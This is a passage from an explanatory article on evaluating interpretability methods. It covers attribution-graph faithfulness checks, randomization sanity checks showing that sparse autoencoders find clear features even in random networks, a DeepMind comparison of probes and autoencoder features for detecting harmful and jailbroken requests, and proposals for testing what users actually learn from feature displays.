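| Next-token match | The model's top prediction with and without transcoder features in place of its MLPs | Same token in 50% of cases |
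| Influence between features | The graph's ranking of effects and the ranking found by removing features | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Response to a change | How the original model and the local replacement model react to the same change | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and worse further on |

The 50% match rate measures how well the features alone can reproduce the model's predictions. This is a strict test because an error in any layer can make the prediction wrong. The rate is less informative about individual graphs, which correct for these errors.

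For the second check, the researchers took 20 prompts, removed each feature in the graph in turn, and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the graph puts all the effects in the right order. The measured correlation was 0.72, so a feature with a strong influence in the graph usually has a strong effect in the model, though there are many exceptions. The comparison ignores the sign of each effect, so it doesn't test whether the graph distinguishes support from inhibition. It also checks only the order of the effects, not their exact sizes.

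The third check is the most demanding. The local replacement model, which the graph describes, matches the original model exactly until something is changed. The researchers made the same change to a feature in both models, then compared how the activations shifted in the layers after it. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two shifts of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 0.4, so the replacement model seems to get the size of the effect roughly right at this distance.

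The errors build up over more layers. The direction of the shift becomes gradually less accurate, while its size can become completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect normalization is the cause, because the replacement model holds it fixed. They froze attention in both models for this test, so it can't detect errors from changes in attention.

The researchers acknowledge that this decay seems to conflict with the successful interventions. Part of the explanation is probably that the interventions are a less demanding test. They check whether a group of features makes an answer more or less likely, at the most favourable range of layers, while the third check compares whole patterns of activation. In a graph, a claim about what a feature does a layer or two later deserves more trust than a claim about its effect at the end of a long path.

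### Clear features in random networks

The checks so far take it for granted that the features themselves mean something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, questioned this by applying the randomization test from image work to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of several versions of each:

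- the trained model
- versions with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones, with or without the trained token embeddings
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which every token got a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that no word had a stable representation

A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer.

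This is probably because even a random network turns each word into its own consistent list of numbers. An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "dashboard" in such a network, whose excerpts and label would be clear even though the network has learned nothing about dashboards. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder might be describing the network faithfully, because the network only preserves the structure of its input.

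They also found a difference that the scores don't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the random models, later features still responded to only one token or a few. The shading on a dashboard is therefore a useful clue. If the same word is shaded in all twenty excerpts, the feature could come from an untrained network. That explanation is less likely if the shaded words vary but share one idea.

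Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that this criticism partly applies to interventions too, even though a random network gives no sensible answers to change. They left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at random values throughout training, and in another they froze the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above.

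One test of causal editing used facts about cities. For example, software replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained one scored 0.72. On automated interpretability, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90, respectively.

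These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the soft-frozen directions could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of about 0.6 to almost any useful direction. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active and therefore its excerpts, was also trained. The stricter versions did worse. With a fully random decoder, causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version at the same settings. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

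Even so, random directions did much better than they would have if the test measured only feature quality. The editing test trains software to choose which of the 73,728 features to copy, and such a large search can find a combination that works even when the directions are random. Researchers who try features, layers and strengths until an intervention succeeds run the same risk. Birardi and Paulo's comparison with randomly chosen features, tuned by the same kind of search, is the right kind of safeguard.

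Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, to check autoencoders' features against the truth. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were mostly the common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its features don't match the directions that produced them.

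The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. They did not test transcoders, the basis of most attribution graphs, but they say the same method would work on them.

### Looking for harmful requests

Another way to judge features is to test whether they help with a practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. They trained detectors on some kinds of request and jailbreak and tested them on others. They expected detectors built from a few clear features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because such features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

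Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly less well on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when the team trained it on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, apparently because the reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent. Someone who examines a prompt through its active features would lack that information too, however carefully they read the dashboards.

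Among several possible explanations, Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder did not fail and the probe found a useful mixture of concepts. They also note that the comparison slightly favoured the probes, because the team had used autoencoder features to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and had removed these before training the probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods were about as good at spotting such problems in a dataset, though they did not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

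After these and similar results, the DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority. It doubted that autoencoders or related methods such as transcoders would transform the field, but still expected them to be useful for exploring failures that nobody understands. Such exploration is much closer to the purpose of a feature browser than detecting harmful requests is. A probe can flag a harmful request, but only if someone already knows what to look for, and it doesn't show what else the model represented about the prompt.

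The team also explained why browsers can disappoint people even when average interpretability scores are high. The averages usually count every feature equally, while users mostly see the features that are active most often. In a dictionary of 100 features, for example, 95 clear ones might each be active on 0.1% of tokens and 5 muddled ones on 10% each. The dictionary is 95% clear, but an average token activates 0.095 clear features and 0.5 muddled ones, so about 84% of what the user sees is muddled. Weighting each feature's score by how often it is active corrects for this.

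### The person at the screen

The 2018 standard was about what users come to believe, which none of the broad checks above measures. The checks in *Circuit Tracing* compare one model with another. In both randomization studies of autoencoders, a language model wrote the labels and judged them. The DeepMind team compared detectors. High scores on all of these checks would show that a display contains good information, but not that people draw the right conclusions from it.

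Borowski and colleagues came closer with image networks by counting how often people correctly predicted a unit's response. They found that photographs helped people more than synthesized images did, which they could not have learned by measuring the network alone.

The addition features would suit a similar experiment, because their operand plots show which sums activate them. Participants could study a feature's excerpts and then say whether 47 + 28 would activate it. For the "_6 + _9" feature the answer is no, but anyone who had made the researchers' original mistake would say yes. Other participants could see the graph for 36 + 59 and predict what happens when "_9" is suppressed. The correct prediction is that the last digit becomes unreliable. An answer of 92 would suggest that the participant had read too much into the graph.
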